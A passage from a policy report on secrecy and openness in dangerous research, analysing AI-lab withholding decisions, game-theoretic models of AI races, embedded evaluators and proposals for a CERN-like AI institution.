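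If the institute's figure applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar cyber skills would have appeared between August and November 2026. One that matched Astra would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are rough, but they suggest that keeping a model closed gives defenders months rather than years.

A lead of a few months may be long enough to fix software but not to produce a vaccine. It is also worth a great deal to a company that sells AI models, so how long a company keeps a model closed doesn't show why it does so.

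A company's behavior after open models catch up is more informative. Once anyone can download a model with the same hacking skills, restricting those skills in a closed model protects hardly anyone. If the company still refuses to let ordinary customers use them, it should have to give another reason. The company could still justify withholding the weights, because the model may have other dangerous abilities that the open ones lack.

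### Can outsiders tell safety from commercial secrecy?

The main objection to applying the European rule to AI is that "as closed as necessary" means little when the developer decides what is necessary. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought established procedures for deciding what to publish could prevent laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to withhold research. Seven years later, companies have detailed procedures for deciding whether to release a model, but outsiders can see very little of how they decide whether to publish a paper.

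A company concerned mainly with misuse would withhold whatever helps attackers, even if it had no commercial value, and would publish harmless results even if they were embarrassing. One concerned mainly with competition would withhold useful training methods and unflattering comparisons. The limits on Astra's cyber functions fit a concern with misuse. The missing prompts and the reported embargo on strategic papers fit a concern with competition, as do the blocked comparisons with Gemini, if that report is true.

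Companies can reply that this distinction is too simple. A training method may be useless to a criminal but help a less careful competitor build a dangerous model sooner, so withholding it could be a sincere safety measure. This may be true, but the same argument would justify withholding almost anything valuable, and its conclusion always matches the company's commercial interest. One test is whether the company shares the method in confidence with people who aren't competitors, such as government scientists or academics who study AI safety. If it refuses them too, safety becomes a less convincing explanation.

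Companies could help most by recording each paper or result they withhold, with the reason, the person who decided and the date of the next review. An outside auditor could read a sample and publish only the totals, such as how many papers concerned weapons or hacking and how many concerned training methods. DeepMind says researchers know in advance under its process what they can publish, so the auditor would also need to see papers that employees abandoned early, because a record of finished manuscripts alone would make the restrictions look milder than they are.

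A mixed motive doesn't make a decision wrong. Anthropic may have wanted publicity for Mythos Preview and still have been right to keep it from attackers. An auditor reviewing an individual decision should therefore ask mainly whether the danger was real and whether a smaller restriction would have been enough. Motive matters more when nobody outside the company can inspect the decision, because the public then has to rely on the company's account.

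Taking the decision away from the company doesn't solve the problem by itself. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, an earlier model, because of cyber risks. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim cites a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government would approve access "customer by customer". Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that officials had not defined a standard for when a model was safe to release. Commercial secrecy is less likely to be the reason for a delay when officials order it, but without a standard nobody could check whether this delay was necessary.

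In November OpenAI named four outside organisations whose assessors would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. It doesn't list decisions to withhold research, although assessors working inside the company would be well placed to review them.

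## Does secrecy make a technology race more dangerous?

AI companies keep much of their work secret from competitors, as governments do when they race to build a new weapon. The usual argument that secrecy makes races more dangerous is that racers who can't see how far the others have got have to guess, and those who fear the worst will hurry and take less care. In mathematical models built by economists and political scientists, the effect of secrecy depends on what the racers reveal and whether they can respond to what they learn.

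### Capabilities, methods and safety knowledge

Suppose the virologists are competing with another laboratory. They could reveal a capability by announcing that they can identify the mutations that let the virus attach to human cells. They could also publish their method, or share safety knowledge by explaining how they kept the experiment from producing a dangerous virus.

News of a capability shows the other laboratory how far behind it is but doesn't make it better at research. Disclosing a method helps it catch up, and sharing safety knowledge lets it take the same precautions sooner.

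These kinds of knowledge overlap. Even the news that something works can be a clue to the method, as it was with horsepox. A technique that makes an AI model reliably follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Still, a company can often disclose one kind without the others, as AI companies do in their system cards.

### The fear of a German bomb

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The Americans knew little about the German project and assumed that it was a serious rival, although it never came close to a bomb. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider this uncertainty part of the reason the United States put speed ahead of safety. They quote Einstein's later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known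 the Germans would fail. (They say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt died in 1945.)

Niels Bohr, who had reluctantly supported Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, came to believe that secrecy between countries was itself a danger. In June 1950 he sent the United Nations an open letter calling for an "open world", in which countries would have free access to information about each other. He thought only mutual openness could remove the suspicion driving them to arm.

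The German case supports Bohr less clearly than it seems to, because fear of a German bomb helped to start the American project but wasn't needed to keep it going. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers showing that the German project was still at an early stage, but the Americans didn't slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

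It is also hard to see how openness could have worked in wartime. The Americans would not have believed a German announcement that there was no bomb, because a government close to having one would have said the same. If the Germans had been as close to a bomb as the Americans were, accurate information would have given the Americans a reason to hurry more.

A similar misjudgement is possible with AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would be more powerful still. They also point out that nobody can count AI capability the way spies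 count planes or missiles, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

### When the most capable team always wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

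The teams' behaviour depends on their enmity, e. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of almost s − Δ, whereas losing is worth (1 − e)s to it. The second team therefore gains by cutting its safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its own safety no higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With a lead of 1, the leader can be completely safe.

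A team that knows only its own capability takes care if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway, and takes risks if it is weak. The danger then comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if all the other teams are weak too.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two invented races between two teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability affects the result more than cutting corners does.

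| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 and enmity = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 0.5 and enmity = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Both races are safest when the teams know nothing, so Armstrong and colleagues describe knowledge here as an information hazard. They thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that now test their models constantly can't return to that ignorance.

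The teams can realistically either keep their capabilities private or reveal them, and the safer choice differs between the two races. Disclosure raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the race where ability matters most and the teams are bitter enemies, but lowers it from 78% to 67% in the other. The model is therefore a poor argument for secrecy in general. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the teams from building the trust needed for an agreement.

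### When luck matters

The assumption that the highest score always wins is unrealistic, since a research team can be ahead and still lose to a lucky rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a probability. In their model two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and each state's performance, k, is its capability x minus its safety s. State i beats state j with probability:

e^(mk_i) / (e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j))

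Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each team has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, which is what the model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes.

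Early research usually has low decisiveness because nobody knows which efforts will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a country that rushed might have gained nothing. By 1942 physicists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the race had become more decisive and that this encouraged the Americans to take more risks.

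Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, whatever the states know. It also affects whether they should reveal their capabilities. If disclosure shows that they are far apart, the weaker state has little reason to take risks and the stronger one can be careful without falling behind. If it shows that they are close, each is tempted to cut back on safety to get ahead.

The temptation to sacrifice safety is strongest when m is high, because a small sacrifice can then decide the race. When m is low, the same sacrifice barely helps, so even two equal states remain careful. Under secrecy, a weak state knows that it is probably behind but not by how much, and it keeps sacrificing safety even when m is fairly low. Public information is therefore safer than private information unless m is high.

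In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the answer changes when m is about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. That threshold depends on the values they chose for capability and enmity. Openness may also add little risk. With the same values, the formulas for a race that the leader is certain to win give a disaster risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

If races do become more decisive towards the end, the model suggests revealing capabilities early and hiding them later. This would be difficult in practice, because a country that suddenly stopped publishing its progress would alarm its rivals. They could draw the same conclusion that Flyorov drew from the silence of the American physics journals.

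### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40.

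Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. But the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, and it built most of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after that. Officials may have ordered some of them earlier, but ignorance can't fully explain the buildup.

The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 publicly demonstrated what the Soviet Union could do. The United States sped up its own programme in response and launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

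These examples show that each pattern in the model can occur, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. A proper test would need many races, including some that don't fit the model.

### Seeing whether a rival is racing

In both of these models, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real companies can watch each other for years and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which they can do this. The paper appeared in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

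In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Once the leader goes beyond it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently.

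Racing means both firms develop at full speed forever, while pacing means both advance at g, the speed of safety research. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival improves, so each is tempted to speed up.

A firm may still choose to pace if it expects its rival to start racing as soon as it sees any cheating. The cheat would then gain a lead but face the danger of a race. Secrecy weakens this threat. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, until it deploys its new model. During that time a cheat can build a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival can't close this gap later, because by then both firms are at full speed.

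How much secrecy the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters happen while capability is ahead of safety. Let α measure how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how fast it shrinks as its rival improves. If the hazard is constant, there are three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag. Racing is worth more than pacing even when the rival races too.
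- If the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) but below (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than some limit.
- If the hazard is (1 − g)α or higher, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a cheat whom nobody has noticed.

In the last two cases, pacing is possible but not guaranteed. However long the lag, both firms will race if each expects the other to. Transparency lets firms that already hope to cooperate check on each other, but it can't give other firms that hope.

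### A worked example

This example applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to numbers invented for this report. Let α = 1, β = 0.5, g = 0.5 and r = 0.6, where r is the discount rate, which measures how strongly a firm prefers profit now to profit later. Suppose the hazard is 0.3. If time is in years, this means about a 26% chance of disaster in a year spent beyond the safe level.

Starting from a profit rate of 1, permanent pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.35, or about 2.86. The value of cheating, B(L), combines the profits from racing unnoticed with those from the open race that follows:

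B(L) = 6.67 − 4.17e^(−0.15L)

If the hazard is 0.4 instead, the value of cheating is 4 − 2e^(−0.25L). The value of pacing stays at 2.86, because firms that pace never face the hazard.

| Lag in years | Value of cheating, hazard 0.3 | Value of cheating, hazard 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.08 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 3.58 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 4.01 | 3.06 |

At a hazard of 0.3, cheating becomes worth more than pacing when the lag exceeds about 0.60 years, or seven months. At a hazard of 0.4, the threshold is about 2.24 years. When a technology is more dangerous, secrecy can therefore last longer before cheating becomes the better choice, because the cheat has more to fear from the race it would start.

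The example also shows that transparency may not prevent a race when firms count only their own lost profits and heavily discount the future. These firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard is at least 0.25. At a hazard of 0.2, or about an 18% chance of disaster in a year, both would race even if each could see everything the other did. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

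### Why the models disagree

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that discover they are evenly matched take hardly any precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two evenly matched firms that can see each other's capabilities are well placed to cooperate, because in this model each can respond later to what the other does. Information about capabilities is dangerous if racers can use it only to decide how hard to compete, but useful if it helps them enforce a bargain.

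AI companies seem to be in both situations. They release new models every few months, so they have time to notice that a competitor has sped up and to respond. But if a breakthrough gave one company a permanent advantage, the others couldn't punish it afterwards, and the last stage of the race would be more like the model with one choice.

Even in that model, knowing who is ahead can help if the teams can still make a deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. The pledge reduces the teams' effective enmity because they have less to lose from a rival's victory. If the winner gives away half its profits, and the teams consider the donation 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by about 44%. Bova and colleagues find that a wider range of pledges often suits every team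 when all capabilities are public. This assumes that the winner keeps its promise, even though it may be powerful enough to break it.

There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind or had just seen their opponent choose it.

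This suggests that seeing a rival's behaviour can spread carelessness, although it may spread caution too. The evidence is weak, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The players could always see each other's moves, so the experiment didn't compare openness with secrecy. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the disasters in the models were shared.

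### Sharing methods can tighten a race

A racer that shares its methods, and not only how capable it is, also changes how capable its rivals are. In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom argued that publishing code and scientific results could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A leader with only a small lead may be unable to pause for safety work without losing the race. He thought disclosing capabilities might have the same effect, but considered openness about safety measures more clearly beneficial.

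The model he built with Armstrong and Shulman shows why. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Suppose it publishes methods that help its rival halve a lead of 0.4. Its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Sharing safety knowledge can have the opposite effect. If it halves the speed that a team must give up for a given level of safety, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. (This small extension is not in the paper, which keeps the cost of safety fixed.)

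It would be too simple to conclude that racers should hide their methods and publish their safety research. A safety technique that also improves performance could help a rival catch up, and the model leaves out the other benefits of open science.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also share methods on the condition that its rival stops racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between two states towards a breakthrough in AI. In the model, research brings useful discoveries along the way but can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the proposed bargain, the weaker state stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

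If the leading state shares technology with the weaker one in a way that keeps the gap between them the same, the race doesn't get closer. The weaker state gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader can expect to reach the breakthrough first. There should also be fewer accidents, since only one state is doing experiments.

When the stakes are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the states can agree when the weaker one is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share anything.

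Paying the weaker state to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. The leader would keep advancing until the weaker state was no longer a threat, and then it could stop paying. A weaker state that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the weaker state close enough to start racing again.

Stafford and Trager also consider a weaker state that can do research in secret and a leader that can hide its discoveries. Both possibilities make agreement harder, but in some cases the states can still reach the bargain without seeing everything. For example, secret research may not be worth the risk if the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents would do serious harm.

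One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to an early draft by the United States and the Soviet Union because it would permanently divide the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The final version promised countries without the weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

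The treaty probably helped, although protection by nuclear-armed allies matters too. The evidence on sharing technology is mixed. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

If the leader in a technology race publishes its methods, rivals can use them whether or not they show restraint, so the leader has less to offer in return for an agreement. An AI company or government that hopes to trade methods for restraint therefore has a reason to keep some of them secret. It would also need methods that are valuable but don't bring a rival much closer to the dangerous technology, and these may be harder to find in AI than in nuclear power.

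### Can an evaluator reveal capabilities without methods?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company and can see its models before release. They mention METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The evaluator could publish a model's scores on agreed tests, or report that the model had passed a threshold, without revealing its code or how the company trained it.

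In the worked example with a hazard of 0.3, pacing fails if a firm can race unnoticed for more than about seven months. An evaluator who reported every three months could catch such a firm in time, but an annual report would usually be too late.

The evaluator's findings also have to reach the company's competitors. The assessors OpenAI named in November could make the company safer, but they won't help Anthropic or Google see whether OpenAI is racing unless someone also publishes how capable its unreleased models are.

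Competitors would learn something about methods too. They might infer where to invest from a sudden improvement on mathematics tests, and an evaluator who worked in several companies could accidentally carry ideas between them. These leaks would reveal much less than publishing the training method would. The evaluator could reduce them further by reporting a few broad levels instead of exact scores.

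Pacing also requires the firms to agree on how fast is safe, which is a harder problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms always know exactly how far safety research has got and whether they have gone beyond it. Nobody has such a measure for AI. Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, and safety is probably harder to measure. Even an evaluator with perfect access could find that a company was moving quickly but be unable to show that it had broken an agreement.

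The models also assume that disclosures are accurate, but Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet capabilities, and a company that wanted to avoid attention might understate its own. An evaluator can check a boast fairly easily by asking for a demonstration. It is much harder to establish that a company has no stronger AI model hidden elsewhere, and the Americans lacked this kind of assurance about Germany. The evaluator would need to see computer use, staffing and spending as well as the AI models the company chose to show.

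Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and an agreement between two companies may not last if a third can race in secret. More competitors can also make disclosure more dangerous. In the invented race with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster when capabilities are public rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI system causes no danger until the company deploys it publicly, though they cite a METR report on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Their model therefore leaves out the harm that an agent with access to a company's computers could do long before a release. An evaluator who saw such a system early might prevent an accident even if competitors never learned about it, which is a reason to have evaluators even where pacing is impossible.

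The same arrangement would be much harder to accept between countries. A government might let a domestic organisation inspect its AI companies, but a rival government would have little reason to trust the results, and few governments would admit a rival's inspectors to their most advanced laboratories. Some proposals would avoid inspection by having countries do part of the research in a joint institution.

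## Would a shared institution modelled on CERN help?

CERN is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly own and fund. Its physicists collide particles in large machines to learn what matter is made of. Countries that had fought each other shortly before it was founded have run it together for more than 70 years, and it publishes its findings. Many people who want AI to be safer, or more European, have therefore called for a "CERN for AI". Some of them mean an open research centre, while others mean a secret laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced systems.

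### How CERN works

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in force since September 1954, limits the organisation to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character", mainly on high-energy particles. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". Both rules appear in the treaty text from FCDO (1960), the British foreign ministry, so they predate the changes governments made to the convention in 1971.

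These rules apply to CERN but not to its readers, who can use a published result however they like. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) compares CERN's rule with a declaration by a similar international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". A laboratory cannot enforce that condition once it has published its results.

A council of member states runs CERN. Each state has one vote, but contributions depend on national income, so richer states pay more. Most decisions need a simple majority, but approving a new research programme takes two-thirds of all member states, and admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote. States that join late help pay for equipment the others have already bought. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

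CERN's member states promise to make it easier to exchange scientific information, but no state has to share anything if it thinks doing so would harm its security. This exception does little damage in particle physics, where governments have few secrets, but members of a joint AI laboratory could use it to withhold almost everything important.

### Who founded it, and why

In the usual story, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi won the support of UNESCO, the UN body for science and culture, and European governments then worked out the details.

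Seifert gives a different account in a blog post. He thinks de Broglie did little except lend his name, and that the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did most of the work. Amaldi had avoided fission research during the war. In 1946 he turned down a job in Chicago with his old teacher Enrico Fermi because military secrecy surrounded the work there. He wanted a large European accelerator with no military involvement, partly to stop scientists from leaving for the United States.

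According to Seifert, Rabi heard about the plan from a friend of Amaldi's and saw how it could serve American interests. It would help bring West Germany back into Europe. It would also draw European physicists into a field that didn't need reactors, which might slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

Seifert calls his account close to propaganda and says it rests on about 20 hours of research and a good deal of inference. His explanation of Rabi's motives is therefore best treated as a plausible guess. It does fit other evidence, since CERN's convention confines its laboratories to particle research. The record of the 1953 conference that approved the convention, on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl, lists 12 participating states, including West Germany and Yugoslavia but not the United States or the Soviet Union.

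Several of CERN's early supporters had met while advising a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed to the commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. CERN came later and covered a part of nuclear physics that nobody needed for a bomb.

CERN also didn't end the competition over weapons, even among its own members. Britain and France, both founding members, tested their first atomic bombs in 1952 and 1960. Seifert guesses that American support for CERN may have delayed the French bomb by two to ten years, but he doesn't explain how he got those figures. The history is good evidence that countries can share harmless science while competing over dangerous technology, but it gives little reason to think that sharing the science stops the competition.

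### The case for copying it

The simplest argument for a shared institution is that a group of countries can afford equipment that none of them could buy alone, and scientists from small countries get to use it. CERN's visiting scientists also take what they have learned back to their own universities and companies.

A joint laboratory could also let its members all know how far the research has got. If scientists from several countries work on the same project, their governments don't have to rely on spies or exaggerated public claims to judge each other's progress. That would make it easier to agree on a slower pace, because colleagues in the same building would quickly notice if anyone sped up.

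Sharing results would also give members less reason to race, because each would receive a discovery even if another member made it first.

The last argument is that a public institution could let elected governments, rather than companies, choose what to withhold, and could pay for safety research that no company finds profitable. This is an improvement only if the governments explain their decisions, since they have their own reasons for secrecy.

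### An open European centre

Hoos and Irgens, who help to lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a research centre closely modelled on CERN. A coalition of European and like-minded countries would found it by treaty and guarantee it public funding for decades. The centre would be mostly in one place, and neither companies nor the European Commission would control it.

They list six features that they think made CERN successful, including its treaty, its stable funding and its independence from industry. The list doesn't include CERN's rules on publication or military work, so a government could adopt all six features and still run a secret laboratory. The centre would probably still be fairly open, since they want scientists to visit for a while and take home what they learn.

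### Two levels of security

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki et al., 2024) sets out the general idea, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) gives a design for the institution. The think tank estimated in 2024 that the institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. That may already be too low, since Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

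The institution would have two tracks. On the first, programme directors would pay universities and companies across Europe to work on ambitious problems for five to seven years. On the second, the institution's own teams would work together in one place, often under tight security. Nearly all the sensitive research would be on the second track.

Juijn and colleagues propose "multi-level security", which uses RAND's scale of security levels from 1 to 5. Most research would be in a lower tier at levels 1 and 2, which can stop amateurs and opportunistic criminals. The most capable models and some work on cyber defence would be in an upper tier at levels 3 and 4. Level 4 can probably stop the ordinary operations of the best state hackers, but only level 5 offers a plausible defence against their highest-priority operations. Juijn and colleagues would move to level 5 later if the work became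 valuable enough. A laboratory with €30 billion that was trying to match the leading American companies would probably need level 5 from the start.

The plan also has three ways of releasing an AI model, depending on the danger:

- publish the weights
- license the weights to approved companies
- keep the weights and let customers use the model through the institution's own service

The institution that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would differ from CERN in other ways. It would accept private money and give more votes to countries that invest more. It would also use an existing form of EU partnership instead of a new treaty, which could take years to negotiate. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, took this form and was running ten months after the Commission proposed it.

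### The Commission's programmes

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since described two kinds of programme in those terms, one that pays for large data centres and one that supports scientists who use AI.

In July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven data centres called AI gigafactories. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) put the public funding at €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors. These totals call for some caution. According to the Romanian news report *Fabricile AI ale Europei primesc undă verde* (Libertatea), up to four projects can receive €100 million each at first and €400 million later, and up to three larger ones can receive twice as much. That comes to €5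 billion, so the other half of the public funding presumably depends on national governments.

The initial grants total only €1 billion, which is probably what Stan (2026) means in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* by saying that only about €1 billion is committed. Stan also notes that the chips will still be American. Bids were due by 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC expects to announce its decisions in early 2027.

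The Commission's support for scientists includes RAISE, which asks companies and foundations to give researchers money, data, software or computing time. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that the first pledges, in October 2026, came from organisations including Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI company Mistral. CERN is involved through a plan with Mistral to build a large AI model for physics.

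Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of "playing with words" over its earlier announcements, and the gigafactories give them little reason to change their minds. The programme will pay for computers at several sites. Start-ups, established companies, universities and public bodies will use them for their own purposes, with no common research plan and no duty to publish. A real CERN for AI could still use the gigafactories to train its models.

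### A closed laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making MAGIC the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power. Its member countries would ban everyone else from doing so, make cloud companies enforce the ban, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that refused to join. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN because it keeps unique equipment in one place and controls who can use it.

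They suggest a limit of 10^24 calculations for training one model. Juijn and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which was already on sale, took about 10^25, so the ban would have covered models trained with only a tenth as much computing.

MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks and work in separate groups, and they could go to prison for leaking secrets. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and adds that MAGIC would help stop anyone else from building advanced AI illegally. Any country could join the ban and share in benefits such as new medicines, but only a small, carefully chosen group would see the research.

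| | Members | Budget | Who sees the results | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 12 European states at first, more since | Contributions based on national income | Everyone | No secret research |
| Hoos and Irgens | European and like-minded countries | Large, public and long-term; no figure | Probably most scientists | Not specified |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Everyone for most research; full members and approved firms for the rest | Two tiers |
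| Gigafactories | 18 countries had signed up by July 2026 | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Probably up to each user | EU rules on data and safety |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country that accepts the ban | Shared by members; no figure | Selected staff; members get products that pass a safety check | Among the strictest in the world |

### Is AI enough like particle physics?

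CERN can publish its results without asking its members to give up an advantage, because a new particle is unlikely to give anyone a weapon or a product for decades. But a company can sell an advanced AI model as soon as it is ready, and a model that finds software flaws is immediately useful to both attackers and defenders. The virologists' list of mutations could also be useful within months.

CERN also has a collider that physicists can't find elsewhere. It lies in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long, and a rival would cost billions, take years to build and be impossible to hide. A joint AI institution would have much less of this advantage. Hausenloy and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Inspectors could perhaps watch 30 organisations, but each organisation could also train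 a model without the joint institution. Better algorithms may increase the number of such organisations by reducing the computing a model needs, and someone who steals a finished model can copy it without training anything.

Pathogen research needs even less shared equipment. The virologists could do their experiments in laboratories that many universities already have, so they would have little reason to move to an international one.

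The biggest difference from CERN is how much harm publication can do. If the virologists worked for an organisation with CERN's convention, it would have to make their list public. Most biology is harmless enough for such a rule to work. Leo Szilard, who had tried to keep fission secret in 1939, later helped to propose a European laboratory for molecular biology modelled on CERN. It opened in the 1970s and runs large public databases of genetic sequences. The rule would fail only for the small share of results that are dangerous, but a special institution would be most useful for those results.

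Fusion power is an intermediate case. The members of ITER, an experimental reactor in France, include the United States, China and Russia, so rival powers can share an expensive project when any profit is a long way off. Even so, the ITER agreement allows publication to be delayed so that members can protect their inventions. This delay protects the commercial value of a result but does nothing to prevent its misuse.

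### Giving up CERN's openness

Both plans that explain how they would handle dangerous AI results abandon CERN's rule on publishing. MAGIC would keep nearly all its research secret. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrecy on this scale is possible because the American military hid the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, although it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But while the project's secrecy largely worked against the American public, Soviet spies inside it sent details of the bomb to Moscow.

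Petropoulos and colleagues would keep most research open and set stricter limits on secrecy than AI companies do. A programme that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its funding. The institution would also disclose what its models could do, even during training.

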